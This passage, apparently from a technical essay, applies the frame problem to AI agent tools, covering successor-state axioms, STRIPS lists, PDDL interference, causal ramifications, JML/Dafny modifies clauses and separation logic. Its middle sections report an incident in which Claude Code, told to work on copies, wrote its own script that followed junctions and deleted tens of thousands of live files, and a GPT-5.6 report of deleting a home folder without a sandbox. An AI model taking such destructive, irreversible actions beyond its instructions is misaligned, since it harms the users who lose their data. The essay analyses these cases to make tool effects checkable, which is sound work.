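AlertsOn(do(a, s)) ≡ a = on ∨ ∃i (a = mark(i)) ∨ (AlertsOn(s) ∧ a ≠ off)

The term with mark(i) reflects the last step of `mark_invoice_paid`, which would be easy to forget because the diff for invoice 17 doesn't show it.

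A reviewer can use such axioms to work out the result of a plan before anyone runs it. Suppose a manager switches alerts off and the agent then marks invoice 17 as paid. With a = mark(17), the middle term is true, so alerts end up on. If the agent reopens invoice 17 instead, the first two terms are false, and the third depends on whether alerts were on before that action. Applying the axiom to the manager's action, a = off, makes every term false, so alerts stay off. This method is called *regression* because it replaces each question about a later situation with one about an earlier situation, until only questions about the starting situation remain.

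For 50 tools and 200 facts, Reiter's method needs 200 successor-state axioms and 50 formulas for the conditions under which each tool can run, or 250 in place of 20,000. It also needs axioms stating that differently named actions are different. For 50 tools that means 1,225 pairs, but a program can generate those axioms or compare the names instead. The 200 successor-state axioms are not unreasonably long, because the length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fact (Brachman and Levesque, 2005, *Actions*).

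### What the completeness assumption demands

The method depends mostly on step 3. Soutchanski stresses that Reiter's method solves the frame problem only "sometimes", for simple actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes, and don't set off further changes through constraints that the effect axioms omit.

In the invoice system, the axiom for notifications therefore has to mention every tool that updates an invoice, because the trigger runs for all of them, even if their code never refers to notifications. Soutchanski assumes that somebody has already included such indirect effects in the effect axioms, and calls this a strong assumption. Lin (2011), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, considers it difficult, if not impossible, to list all of an action's effects in complex domains.

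The assumption also covers everyone else who uses the system. Brachman and Levesque say that this version of the situation calculus can't express hidden outside actions or simultaneous actions, among other things. A colleague's edit therefore has to appear in the theory as a named action that happens before or after the agent's call, not during it. The axiom also can't give a single outcome for a payment request that never gets an acknowledgement.

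Leaving out an effect here is worse than leaving out a frame axiom. Without a frame axiom, the reviewer can't prove that some fact stays the same, and may notice the gap. If an effect is missing from γ+ or γ−, the reviewer can prove something false. Suppose the company adds a fifty-first tool that edits bank details, and nobody updates the axiom for account numbers. The axiom then implies that every call of the new tool leaves account numbers alone.

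Schubert thinks the completeness assumption fails in realistically complex domains and even in some simple ones. A robot that goes to a table will be next to the table, but depending on its route, it may also end up next to a chair beside the table. So going to a thing is not the only way the robot can come to be next to it. We can safely say that the robot comes to be next to the chair only if it goes to the chair or to something near it.

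Schubert therefore keeps the effect axioms and the closure axioms separate, which seems the better model for most business tools. A developer can often say with confidence what a tool always changes, and list other things it might change, without knowing exactly when those other changes happen.

### Why the axioms can't record a redundant write

Even when the completeness assumption holds, a successor-state axiom describes only the values that result from an action. Take the vendor's account number, and suppose for simplicity that only `update_vendor` can change it. The author of the axiom may or may not know that `mark_invoice_paid` saves the existing number again. An author who does know could add this condition to γ+:

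∃i (a = mark(i)) ∧ Account(v, n, s)

But whenever this condition holds, the number was already n and the action doesn't change it. The part F(s) ∧ ¬γ− is then true anyway, so the longer axiom is equivalent to the shorter one and has the same consequences.

The point is general. Replace γ+ by γ+ ∧ ¬F(s), which keeps only the cases where F was false beforehand, and replace γ− by γ− ∧ F(s), which keeps only the cases where it was true. Now every listed condition involves a real change. The new axiom simplifies to:

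F(do(a, s)) ≡ (γ+ ∧ ¬F(s)) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ−)

If F was false before the action, both axioms make it true afterwards exactly when γ+ holds. If F was true, the new axiom keeps it true exactly when γ− doesn't hold, while the old one keeps it true exactly when γ+ holds or γ− doesn't. By Reiter's condition, γ+ and γ− never hold together, so γ+ implies ¬γ− and the two conditions for keeping F true are the same. The axioms are therefore equivalent, even though the old one was built from everything that sets F and the new one only from what changes it.

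In an example from Soutchanski's lectures, the effect axiom for painting covers an object painted blue when it was already blue, while the closure axiom for colour covers only painting in a different colour. Both go into the same successor-state axiom. In another example, a student database, Soutchanski allows a grade change only if the old grade is different, so redundant writes can't happen in that model, although PostgreSQL normally accepts them.

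The situation calculus records the call. A situation is a history of actions, so do(mark(17), s) is a different situation from s even if every fact has the same value in both. But the history contains only each action's name and arguments, like a log of tool calls, and not the writes the action makes.

To reason about writes, the theory needs extra facts. One option is a version number for each item, like the tags that guard against the ABA problem. Another is occlusion, from the logician Erik Sandewall, whose work Schubert discusses. While an action runs, it *occludes* the facts it may affect, so one cannot assume that they keep their values. Opening a door that is already open occludes the door's position, even though it stays the same. The occluded facts are close to a write set, but whoever describes the action still has to know which facts to include.

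### STRIPS lists and the diff

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, took a more practical approach to the problem. Their planner, developed at the Stanford Research Institute, controlled a robot named Shakey. In the simplified form that planners use today, a state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, an *add list* of facts that it makes true, and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false. With − for removing the members of one set from another, the next state is:

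s′ = (s − Del) ∪ Add

The planner carries over everything that isn't on the lists, so it needs no frame axioms. Schubert calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy and shows that it is logically sound when suitable explanation-closure axioms support it. The strategy therefore depends on the lists being complete, as Reiter's method does.

Here is one way to describe the call for invoice 17, with "the account is 4402" as a precondition:

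- s = {pending, account is 4402, alerts are on}
- Del = {pending, alerts are on}
- Add = {paid, account is 4402, alerts are on, notification exists}

"Alerts are on" appears in both lists because the code switches alerts off and then on again. The formula removes this fact and then adds it back, so alerts correctly end up on. Aiello and Georgievski define the next state in the opposite order, as (s ∪ Add) − Del, which would leave alerts off here. The two definitions agree whenever no fact is on both lists, so anyone who writes overlapping lists has to check which definition their planner uses.

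The diff follows from the formula in two steps. A fact that is new in s′ must have come from the add list, so the new facts are Add − s. A fact that has disappeared must have been in s and on the delete list, and the add list can't have put it back, so the lost facts are (Del − Add) ∩ s. The diff is the two together:

D = (Add − s) ∪ ((Del − Add) ∩ s)

For invoice 17, Add − s contains "paid" and "notification exists", and (Del − Add) ∩ s contains "pending". The diff therefore has three facts about two items, the status and the notification, because "pending" and "paid" are both values of the status. Add and Del together contain five facts, which cover all four items the call wrote to.

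So STRIPS lists can record a redundant write, but the formula doesn't require them to. Deleting "account is 4402" from the add list wouldn't change the action's result in any state where it can run, because the precondition already guarantees that fact. "Alerts are on" has to stay in the add list, since the call switches alerts on even if they were off before, but including it in the delete list is optional. Lin describes the add list as the facts an action will make true, so an author could reasonably include the account number or omit it. If the lists are to serve as a write set, whoever maintains them needs an explicit rule that every write goes in.

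### When two actions interfere

When actions can happen at the same time, it starts to matter whether the description includes redundant writes. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the usual notation for planning problems, and Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, extended it with numbers and time. They had to define when two actions may take place at the same moment. For an action a, let Pre(a) be the facts its precondition mentions, and Add(a) and Del(a) its lists. Let Set(a) be the numeric variables it assigns, Read(a) those whose values it uses, and Inc(a) those it only increases or decreases. Two actions a and b are *non-interfering* if all of these hold, with the first three also holding when a and b swap places:

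1. Pre(a) ∩ (Add(b) ∪ Del(b)) = ∅, so neither adds or deletes a fact that the other's precondition mentions.
2. Add(a) ∩ Del(b) = ∅, so neither deletes a fact that the other adds.
3. Read(a) ∩ Set(b) = ∅, so neither assigns a variable that the other reads.
4. Set(a) ∩ Set(b) ⊆ Inc(a) ∩ Inc(b), so both may assign the same variable only by increasing or decreasing it.

These conditions depend on what the two descriptions list, not on the starting state or on what would differ after a particular run.

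Suppose the vendor's account number is a numeric variable, and the description of `mark_invoice_paid` includes the redundant assignment `account := account`. This puts the account number in both Set and Read. A colleague's edit that saves a new number also has the account number in Set, so conditions 3 and 4 fail and the planner can't schedule the two actions at the same time, which prevents a lost update. If the developer had omitted the assignment because it changes nothing, the account number would not cause a conflict, and the planner could schedule both at once.

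Whether two actions meet the conditions also depends on how their descriptions express a change. In Berenson and colleagues' example of a lost update, two transactions add to the same total. If each action simply increases the total, condition 4 allows both, and neither addition is lost. If each reads the total, adds to it and assigns the result, condition 3 fails, as it should, because one could erase the other's addition.

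*The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an overview of a planning competition that used an extended version of the language, calls this definition "very conservative". For example, condition 1 forbids an action from making a fact true at the same moment that another action needs it to be true, even though this does no harm. Fox and Long made the rule strict because a precondition can also require a fact to be false, in which case adding the fact does interfere, and because they wanted a test that a planner could carry out quickly. When the test is too strict, the planner runs one action after the other and loses some time, which in an accounts system is usually much less harmful than losing a correction to a vendor's bank details.

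The competition's organisers had to change condition 1 when they allowed *derived predicates*, facts that a planner computes from other facts by a rule. An action may then affect another action's precondition without listing any fact in that precondition. Determining exactly when this happens requires either non-trivial reasoning or access to the state in which the actions run. The revised definition instead treats two actions as interfering whenever one could influence the other's precondition through the rules.

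## Indirect effects, aliases and the choice of what counts as state

A planner can't predict the notification about invoice 17 from a description of `mark_invoice_paid` that mentions only the status, because the notification comes from a trigger on the invoices table. The *ramification problem* is how to derive such indirect effects from an action's direct effects and the rules of the system. The alternative is to list every effect under every action, and Lin gives an example where that would be very hard. In C, a *pointer* is a variable that leads to a location in memory. Changing the value there through one pointer also changes it for every other pointer to that location, and a large program may have many of them. A single rule covers all these effects by stating that if two pointers lead to the same location, the value there is the same through both.

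### Which side of a constraint gives way

The simplest way to write such a rule is as a *constraint*, a formula that is true in every possible state. For the trigger, the constraint would be Paid → Notified, meaning that every paid invoice has a notification. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, argue that constraints lack information that a theory of indirect effects needs. Paid → Notified is equivalent to ¬Notified → ¬Paid, so if a clerk deletes the notification about a paid invoice, the invoice could become unpaid to satisfy the constraint again, which would be absurd.

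*Tractable Epistemic Reasoning with Functional Fluents, Static Causal Laws and Postdiction* (2014) recounts McCain and Turner's example of Fred the turkey, who walks only if he is alive. Killing Fred therefore stops him walking, but making him walk doesn't bring him back to life. The same constraint applies in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

Preferring the outcome with the fewest changes doesn't help either. In 1995 Lin described a suitcase with two latches and a spring that opens it whenever both latches are up. If latch 1 is already up and somebody lifts latch 2, we expect the suitcase to open. But the constraint also holds if latch 1 drops and the suitcase stays closed. Each outcome involves two changes, so we can't choose between them by counting.

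McCain and Turner replace constraints with causal laws, which have a direction, and give a test for whether a state s′ can follow a state s. The test starts with the facts that s and s′ share, adds the action's direct effects, and applies the causal laws. The result must be exactly s′. A fact can therefore persist without a cause, but it can change only through the action's direct effects or a causal law. In the suitcase example, "both latches up" causes "open", and no law makes a latch drop, so the second outcome fails the test.

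*Reasoning about Action* (2011) discusses a person holding a spring-loaded suitcase closed. The suitcase is closed before and after, so a diff shows no change, but the suitcase would have opened if the person had let go. Some actions have the direct effect of keeping things as they are, and a description that lists only changes omits that effect.

Some constraints should block an action rather than extend its effects. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses no causal rules and treats whatever follows logically from the stated facts as an indirect effect. If nothing can be both A and B, and an action adds B to something that is already A, the new state is inconsistent. The system detects this and doesn't silently repair it. Databases have both kinds of rule. A check that every paid invoice has an approver could cancel the whole call, while a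 trigger adds writes to it. Anyone predicting a tool's footprint has to know which rules can block a call and which add effects.

### From one direct effect to three

Lin's system combines direct effects with causal rules and compiles them into successor-state axioms. The direct effect Effect(a, φ, F) means that action a makes F true if φ holds beforehand. The causal rule Causes(φ, F) means that φ makes F true in any situation where φ holds. With ¬F in place of F, the action or condition makes F false.

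Five statements are enough for the status and the notification of invoice 17. To keep the example short, suppose the tool runs only on pending invoices without a notification yet.

- Precond(mark, pending ∧ ¬notified)
- Effect(mark, true, paid)
- Causes(paid, ¬pending)
- Causes(pending, ¬paid)
- Causes(paid, notified)

Only the first two are about the tool. The others are rules of the invoice system, and the last one represents the trigger.

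Write init(F) for "F holds before the action" and succ(F) for "F holds after it". For each fact, Lin's procedure collects the conditions E⁺ and R⁺ under which a direct effect or a rule makes it true, and the conditions E⁻ and R⁻ under which one makes it false:

succ(F) ≡ init(E⁺) ∨ succ(R⁺) ∨ (init(F) ∧ ¬(init(E⁻) ∨ succ(R⁻)))

This resembles Reiter's axiom, except that the conditions from the rules refer to the state after the action. For the call on invoice 17, the procedure gives:

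1. succ(paid) ≡ true ∨ (init(paid) ∧ ¬succ(pending))
2. succ(pending) ≡ init(pending) ∧ ¬succ(paid)
3. succ(notified) ≡ succ(paid) ∨ init(notified)

These lines aren't usable yet, because each right-hand side refers to the later state, so the procedure solves them like simultaneous equations. Line 1 reduces to succ(paid) ≡ true. Substituting that into the other two gives succ(pending) ≡ false and succ(notified) ≡ true. The procedure then puts "paid" and "notified" in the STRIPS add list and "pending" in the delete list, having taken one of these three effects from the developer's description and derived the other two from the rules.

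If the company later adds a tool that settles invoices in batches, its developer only has to state that the invoices become paid. The same rule then yields the notifications. With Reiter's method, somebody would also have to remember to add the tool to the axiom for notifications.

Lin's compiled lists include a fact only if the action definitely changes its truth value, so they are not a write set. The redundant write to the bank details would appear in neither list, even if a developer described it as a direct effect.

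### Where the rule and the trigger differ

The rule Causes(paid, notified) applies in every state, but the trigger runs only when a program updates an invoice. Suppose a clerk dismisses the notification about a paid invoice. The database deletes the notification's row, and the invoice stays paid. In Lin's system, the direct effect of the dismissal makes "notified" false while the rule makes it true, so the description is inconsistent.

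One repair is to add a fact, "updated", which is true only immediately after an action that updates the invoice. The trigger becomes Causes(updated ∧ paid, notified). `mark_invoice_paid` makes "updated" true, and dismissing the notification makes it false, so the dismissal now works. But every action that doesn't update the invoice must also make "updated" false, or it will persist and the rule will apply at the wrong time. Like a version number, "updated" is an extra fact about writes.

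Rules that form a loop cause another difficulty. Lin's smallest example is Causes(p, p). If p was false, the axioms leave open whether p is true even after an action unrelated to p. Two triggers that copy a "suspended" flag back and forth between a vendor's record and its account would have the same problem. In a real database, neither flag switches on until something writes to one of them. McCain and Turner's test correctly rules out the flags switching on together, because that change would have no cause outside the loop.

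The order in which the rules apply may also matter. *Reasoning about Action* describes Michael Thielscher's approach, in which the system follows a chain of causal relationships through several intermediate states before it reaches the resulting state. If a chain of triggers changed a value and later restored it, only the intermediate states would differ from the original value.

### The test directory that led to the live project

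The rule about pointers also applies to files, because a file can have more than one name. An *alias* is another name for something that already has one. On Windows, a *junction* looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk, so a program that opens it works on the other folder's contents.

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a copy of the project for testing repairs. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the instructions were to work on copies and leave the original environment alone, and that this was the last of eleven repair jobs, after the first ten had gone well.

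The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted what it found in the directories they pointed to, instead of removing the junctions themselves.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer believes the other 48,218, about 87% of the total, were live files. They included part of the folder where Git, a tool that stores earlier versions of a project, kept its local history. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived without the stored contents, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. After the script finished, the agent told the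 developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

Nearly all of this comes from the developer. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the Reddit post had disappeared by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the story on September 25. The totals add up and the mechanism is ordinary, but the developer reconstructed both the division between mirror files and live files and how the script reached the live project.

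If that explanation is right, the script stayed inside the mirror by name and left it by effect. Someone who checked only that every path began with the mirror's name would have found nothing wrong, and a diff of the mirror's own files would have shown the deletions that the task required. In Lin's notation, one rule covers all 614 junctions:

Causes(leadsTo(d, e) ∧ empty(d), empty(e))

If junction d leads to folder e, emptying d empties e. Removing the junction makes leadsTo(d, e) false but leaves e unchanged. Two commands that name the same folder can therefore have very different footprints. To determine a command's footprint, we need to know what the name leads to when the command runs.

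OpenAI had a related problem that summer. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model was running with full access and no sandbox to confine its commands. It tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally refers to the user's personal folder, as a temporary directory, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The same name could refer to either folder, and only the temporary one was disposable.

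### Fridgeons

The facts considered so far have been obvious ones, like the status of an invoice or the existence of a file. But whether an action leaves most things unchanged depends on which properties we count, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor showed with an invented example. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, and switching it off reverses this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that Fodor was challenging the assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts.

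The effect can be written in one formula: for every particle p, Fridgeon(p) ≡ FridgeOn. The encyclopedia credits this point to Murray Shanahan and concludes that the remaining question is which objects and properties belong in the description. It compares the case to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that time was both green and grue, so experience supports the prediction that later emeralds will be green only if we have some reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

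Fridgeons also break the rule that the diff is part of the write set, which holds only for stored values. The switch is the only thing anyone touches, but the diff contains an entry for every particle. The same happens with any fact a system computes from others. "This vendor has an overdue invoice" may appear on a clerk's screen without being stored anywhere. If the vendor has two overdue invoices, the fact stays true until both are paid, and then it becomes false though no program writes to it. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* proves that, in general, a derived fact disappears exactly when every set of stated facts that supports it has lost a member.

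Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, warn against taking Fodor's version of the frame problem too seriously, and quote his demand for a way to separate "kooky facts" from "computationally relevant ones". In software, counting only stored values removes literal fridgeons and makes the diff part of the write set again. But it doesn't settle which stored values to include, and a developer can store a fridgeon. Suppose the vendors table has 10,000 rows, each with its own copy of the company's payment-alert setting, and a trigger keeps the copies up to date. Switching alerts off then writes to 10,000 rows. In a database with a single copy, the same decision would write to one row.

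### Timestamps, caches, logs and readers

Many tables store the time each row was last saved. If the state includes that time, it works like a version number, so the redundant write to the vendor's bank details does appear in the diff. Other facts about time are less useful to include. The number of days until an invoice is due changes at midnight whatever the agent does, so a diff that covers it will contain entries no action caused.

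A cache is a copy that a program keeps to answer faster. Reading an invoice may put it in the cache, which usually affects only the speed of the next request. But after `mark_invoice_paid` runs, a cached page may keep showing invoice 17 as pending for several minutes, and a clerk who trusts the page may pay it again. The cache belongs in the description if anybody acts on what it contains.

When a system keeps an access log, reading data also writes to the log. If the system records each lookup of a vendor's bank details, every tool that looks them up adds a row, so none of those tools is read-only. An auditor investigating a leak needs those rows, but someone approving a payment probably doesn't, and will find "reads bank details" a more useful description of the tool than "adds a row to a log".

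A message that a person has read is the hardest case. Suppose the agent posts a notification, a manager reads it, and the agent then deletes it. Snapshots taken before the post and after the deletion contain no notification. A log of writes shows that it existed, and a "read" flag, if the database keeps one, shows that someone opened it. We can add that flag to the description of the state, but we can't take a snapshot of what the manager now believes. The manager may also have already phoned the vendor, and deleting the notification doesn't undo the call.

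### Can the choice of facts hide anything?

If a footprint depends on which facts are chosen to describe the state, a developer can shrink it by choosing fewer, and can exclude any change by leaving out the facts it affects. The developer of `mark_invoice_paid` could omit the notifications table and truthfully state that, of the facts listed, the tool changes only the status. A critic may conclude that footprints are worthless as evidence, because whoever describes the state also decides what the footprint contains.

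This does defeat claims that come without a list. "The tool changes only the status" can't be checked until somebody specifies what else they looked at. Once the list is fixed, though, the claim is true or false whatever the developer would prefer, and others can challenge the list itself. Let V be a list of items and D(V) the diff over that list. If a critic extends V to a longer list V′, then

D(V) = D(V′) ∩ V

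Adding items to the list can reveal more changes without hiding any, because every entry in the old diff is still in the new one. By the developer's figures, a diff of the mirror's own files would have had 7,332 entries, and extending the list to the live project would have raised that to 55,550.

A developer can also hide a change by describing an item too coarsely. If the list records only whether the vendor has bank details, replacing account 4402 with a fraudster's account does not show up as a change. As before, a critic can fix this by adding the missing item, here the account number, to the list.

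The reply works only if somebody settles the list before the run and shows it to people with a reason to object. Ideally that person is not the tool's developer, and some recent systems have an operator certify which parts of the state a checker can observe. But reviewers can't object to the omission of a table they don't know about, and whoever approved `mark_invoice_paid` may not have known that the notifications table existed. The list should therefore start from the database's own catalogue of tables and include a reason for each table left out.

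## Declaring what a procedure may modify

Once a company has decided which tables and settings count as state, a developer can declare which of them each procedure may modify. People who verify programs have written such declarations for decades, because describing what a procedure achieves doesn't limit what else it does.

A procedure is usually described by a *precondition*, which must be true before a call, and a *postcondition*, which the procedure guarantees afterwards. For `mark_invoice_paid`, these could be "the invoice is pending" and "the invoice is paid". A procedure that marks the invoice as paid and then deletes every other record in the database still meets this description, because neither condition limits what else the procedure may change.

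The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that tries to prove Java programs correct, gives an example with two counters. The procedure `increment1` adds 1 to the first counter, as its postcondition states. A test sets both counters to 0, calls `increment1`, and asserts that the first counter is now 1 and the second is still 0. OpenJML proves the first assertion but not the second, although `increment1` never touches the second counter.

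This is because a verifier of this type relies on a called procedure's specification and ignores its code. Grahl, Bubel and colleagues write in *Modular Specification and Verification*, a chapter of a book about the Java verifier KeY, that the code may not be available when somebody verifies a program that others will extend. An agent is in much the same position, since it receives a tool's schema but not its code.

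Adding "the second counter is unchanged" to the postcondition fixes the example. But a real program would need such a line for every variable a caller can see, and `increment1` may not have access to all of them. This is the frame problem again, with procedures in place of a robot's actions.

### One list per item, or one per procedure

Reiter, who devised successor-state axioms, also worked on this version of the problem. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, argue that specifications made of preconditions and postconditions become long and hard to change because they can't express briefly that nothing else changes. Their remedy is to adapt explanation closure to procedures. For the status of invoice i, the axiom might be:

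If status(i) differs before and after a call, the call was `mark_invoice_paid`(i) or `reopen`(i).

No specification of any other procedure then has to mention the status of invoices.

A grid can record which procedures may change which items, with a row for each procedure and a column for each item. Borgida and colleagues write the grid by column, listing the procedures that may change each item, while most verification tools write it by row, listing the items each procedure may change. Columns are more convenient for an auditor who wants to know how a bank account number could have changed. But a column, like a successor-state axiom, must be updated whenever somebody adds a tool that changes the item, or it becomes false. With rows, somebody who adds a tool writes a new list for it, and the existing lists stay true.

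A specification could also list what a procedure must leave alone. Grahl and colleagues reject this for a similar reason. The list would have to cover very distant parts of memory, and it couldn't mention anything that a later extension of the program adds.

### Modifies and assignable clauses

JML, the Java Modeling Language, is a notation for writing specifications as comments in Java code. Suppose the accounts system were a Java program. A contract for the invoice tool might then begin like this:

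```
//@ requires inv.status == PENDING;
//@ assignable inv.status, notifications.*;
//@ ensures inv.status == PAID;
void mark_invoice_paid(Invoice inv, BankDetails newDetails)
```

The lines starting with `requires` and `ensures` are the precondition and postcondition. The `assignable` clause lists the memory locations the procedure may assign to, here the invoice's status and every field of the object that holds the notifications. Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich's *Java Modeling Language (JML) Reference Manual* (2026) requires this list to include the target of every assignment in the procedure and everything in the list of any procedure it calls. A developer therefore can't hide a write by moving it into a helper.

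Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the keyword `modifies` for the same purpose. A procedure may always set the fields of objects it creates itself. It would therefore need no permission to create a notification, but it would need permission to add that notification to an existing list.

The list can contain expressions, such as "element i of array a", which OpenJML evaluates in the state before the call. A caller can therefore work out what a procedure might affect before running it, even if the procedure changes i.

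If a procedure has no clause listing what it may modify, OpenJML assumes that it may write to everything, while Dafny assumes that it may write to nothing that already exists. If a procedure has two such clauses, Dafny lets it modify anything that either one lists, but JML lets it modify only what both list. Adding a second line, `assignable inv.vendor.bank`, to the JML contract above would therefore leave the invoice tool without permission to write to anything.

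### Two meanings of "modify"

A clause that lists what a procedure may modify can mean two things:

- **The write reading:** the procedure may write only to listed items.
- **The value reading:** only listed items may have a different value when the procedure ends.

Dafny's manual explicitly adopts the write reading. A procedure may not write to a field outside the list, even if it writes the value already there, or changes the value and later restores it. The manual also classifies JML under the write reading, along with the data-flow contracts of SPARK, a version of the language Ada for critical software. It classifies ACSL, the notation for C programs that the verifier Frama-C uses, under the value reading, and KeY too, even though KeY takes its contracts from JML. The same `assignable` line can therefore carry either guarantee, depending on which tool checked it, and the wording around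 it doesn't show which. Grahl and colleagues, writing about KeY, describe a frame as the locations a method may write to at most, which sounds like the write reading, although KeY has the value reading.

The contract above lists only the status and the notifications. Under the write reading, the verifier rejects `mark_invoice_paid` because its code also assigns the bank details and the payment-alert setting.

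Under the value reading, a verifier has to consider every starting state and every argument that the precondition allows. If alerts were off before the call, they are on afterwards, so an unlisted item has changed. If the caller passes new bank details, those change too. The contract therefore fails under the value reading. Suppose the developer adds "alerts are on, and there are no new bank details" to the precondition. Both items then end as they began, so the contract passes under the value reading but still fails under the write reading.

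| Item | Must the clause list it under the write reading? | Must the clause list it under the value reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Status | yes | yes |
| Notifications | yes | yes |
| Payment alerts | yes | only if alerts might be off at the start |
| Bank details | yes | only if the caller might pass new ones |

The value reading thus follows the effect set, restricted to the starting states and arguments that the precondition allows, while the write reading follows the write sets. A procedure that stays within a list under the write reading also stays within it under the value reading, because the diff is part of the write set. The converse does not hold. The clearest case is the alerts, because the code switches them off and on again, which writes to them but leaves them unchanged at the end.

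OpenJML's practical argument for the write reading is that a person or a tool can check the clause without working out any of the values the program computes. Under the value reading, the checker has to prove that the code restored the old value of every unlisted item it wrote to. The value reading does let a procedure use an item temporarily without declaring it to callers, which does them no harm as long as only one program runs at a time.

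Frama-C's rule for loops falls between these two. A loop can have its own list, and after every iteration each item outside the list must have the value it had before the loop began. A loop that switches alerts off in its first iteration and on again in its last therefore has to list them, but a loop that does both within each iteration doesn't. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint also depended on where one action ends and the next begins.

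A contract with the write reading can express both kinds of guarantee, because a postcondition can fix the final value of an item that the clause lists:

```
//@ requires inv.status == PENDING && newDetails == null;
//@ assignable inv.status, notifications.*, inv.vendor.bank, settings.alerts;
//@ ensures inv.status == PAID && settings.alerts;
//@ ensures inv.vendor.bank == \old(inv.vendor.bank);
```

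`\old` refers to the value before the call. A reviewer learns from this contract that the tool writes to the vendor's bank details and that it leaves them unchanged if there are no new details. Under the value reading, nobody could express that the tool writes to them, because no clause would forbid a write that changes nothing. The write reading therefore seems better for anyone who has to approve what a tool may touch.

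### The frame rule

In *separation logic*, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2000, the precondition itself limits what a program can touch. The logic treats memory as a collection of cells, and the formula x ↦ 3 describes a memory with exactly one cell, at address x, containing 3. The formula P * R, read "P and separately R", describes a memory that we can split into two parts that share no cells, with P true of one part and R true of the other.

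The notation {P} C {Q} means that if program C starts in a memory described by P, it never uses a cell outside that memory, except cells it creates, and if it finishes, Q describes the result. The *frame rule* is then:

From {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}, provided C assigns no variable that is free in R.

A variable is free in R if R depends on its value. Let s be the cell with the invoice's status and b the cell with the vendor's account number, and suppose C only sets the status. We prove the small statement and get the larger one without looking at C again:

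1. {s ↦ pending} C {s ↦ paid}
2. {s ↦ pending * b ↦ 4402} C {s ↦ paid * b ↦ 4402}

This works because the proof of line 1 covers a memory in which the account number doesn't exist. If C read or wrote the account number's cell, it would crash in that memory, and the proof would fail. So C does the same thing in a larger memory and leaves the rest alone. R can describe anything, including tables that somebody adds years later, so a developer can check C by looking only at the cells it uses.

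The real code of `mark_invoice_paid` reads the account number and writes it back, so line 1 is false for it, and its precondition would have to include b. The precondition therefore limits everything the code reads or writes, even redundantly. The frame rule is stricter here than an `assignable` clause, which leaves reads to a separate clause.

The proviso is necessary because ordinary program variables are not memory cells, so the star doesn't separate them. For example, the command n := 5 touches no cell. Without the proviso, we could take R to be "n = 3" and prove that n is still 3 after the command runs.

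Aliases show why the rule needs the star. Suppose x and y are two names for the same cell, which contains 3. With an ordinary "and", x ↦ 3 ∧ y ↦ 3 is true of that cell. Setting the cell at x to 5 also changes the value at y, so it would be wrong to carry y ↦ 3 over. But x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3 is false here, because one cell can't be in both parts. The rule therefore stays valid, and using it requires a proof that x and y refer to different cells.

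The developer whose live project disappeared through a test mirror had no such guarantee. Let "mirror" stand for everything the script could reach through the mirror's folder. If the developer's analysis is right, "mirror * live project" was false before the script started, because junctions in the mirror led into the live project. A correct proof that the script deletes only what it can reach through the mirror would therefore not have shown that the live files were safe.

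### Footprints that grow

Técnico Lisboa's lecture notes, *Software Specification*, teach the frame rule alongside *dynamic frames*, a technique Ioannis Kassios introduced in 2006. Grahl and colleagues use an adapted version of dynamic frames in KeY and motivate it with a program that has two lists, a and b. A procedure adds the number 23 to a, and we want to prove that the size of b stays the same.

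We have to assume that a and b have no memory locations in common. Assuming that they are different lists isn't enough, because some implementations deliberately let two lists share storage to save memory. We can't express this separation with a fixed set of locations, because adding to either list makes it use more memory.

In a dynamic frame, the specification defines a function, say `footprint()`, whose value is a set of locations. The value can change while the program runs, and clauses refer to the function by name. In an example from Grahl and colleagues, a cell stores a number and has the footprint {val}. A later version can also undo the last change, so it stores the old number too, and its footprint is {val, oval}. The procedure that sets the number has the clause `assignable footprint()` in both versions, so a program that uses cells needs no new contract when it receives a cell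 with an undo function. The footprint's own contract requires it to include val and stay within the cell's fields, so whoever writes a new version can't extend it to the rest of the program.

Dafny programmers usually keep the footprint in a field named `Repr`, for "representation", which exists only for the verifier. A typical procedure has the clause `modifies Repr` and the postcondition `fresh(Repr - old(Repr))`. The postcondition means that every object added to the footprint during the call was also created during the call. If two lists have separate footprints, adding to one can't make them overlap, because its footprint can't gain an object that already belonged to the other.

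A vendor's record could have a footprint that includes its notifications. A clause naming that footprint would stay correct without edits, however many notifications the vendor accumulated.

### Working out the effects from the code

*Type-and-effect systems*, which John Lucassen and David Gifford described in 1988, compute a list from the code, so nobody has to write it by hand. A type describes the kind of value an expression produces, such as a whole number. An effect describes which regions of memory evaluating the expression may read or write. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) summarises the purpose of these systems as letting a compiler separate pure computations from those with effects and decide which ones it may move.

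The basic rules are simple:

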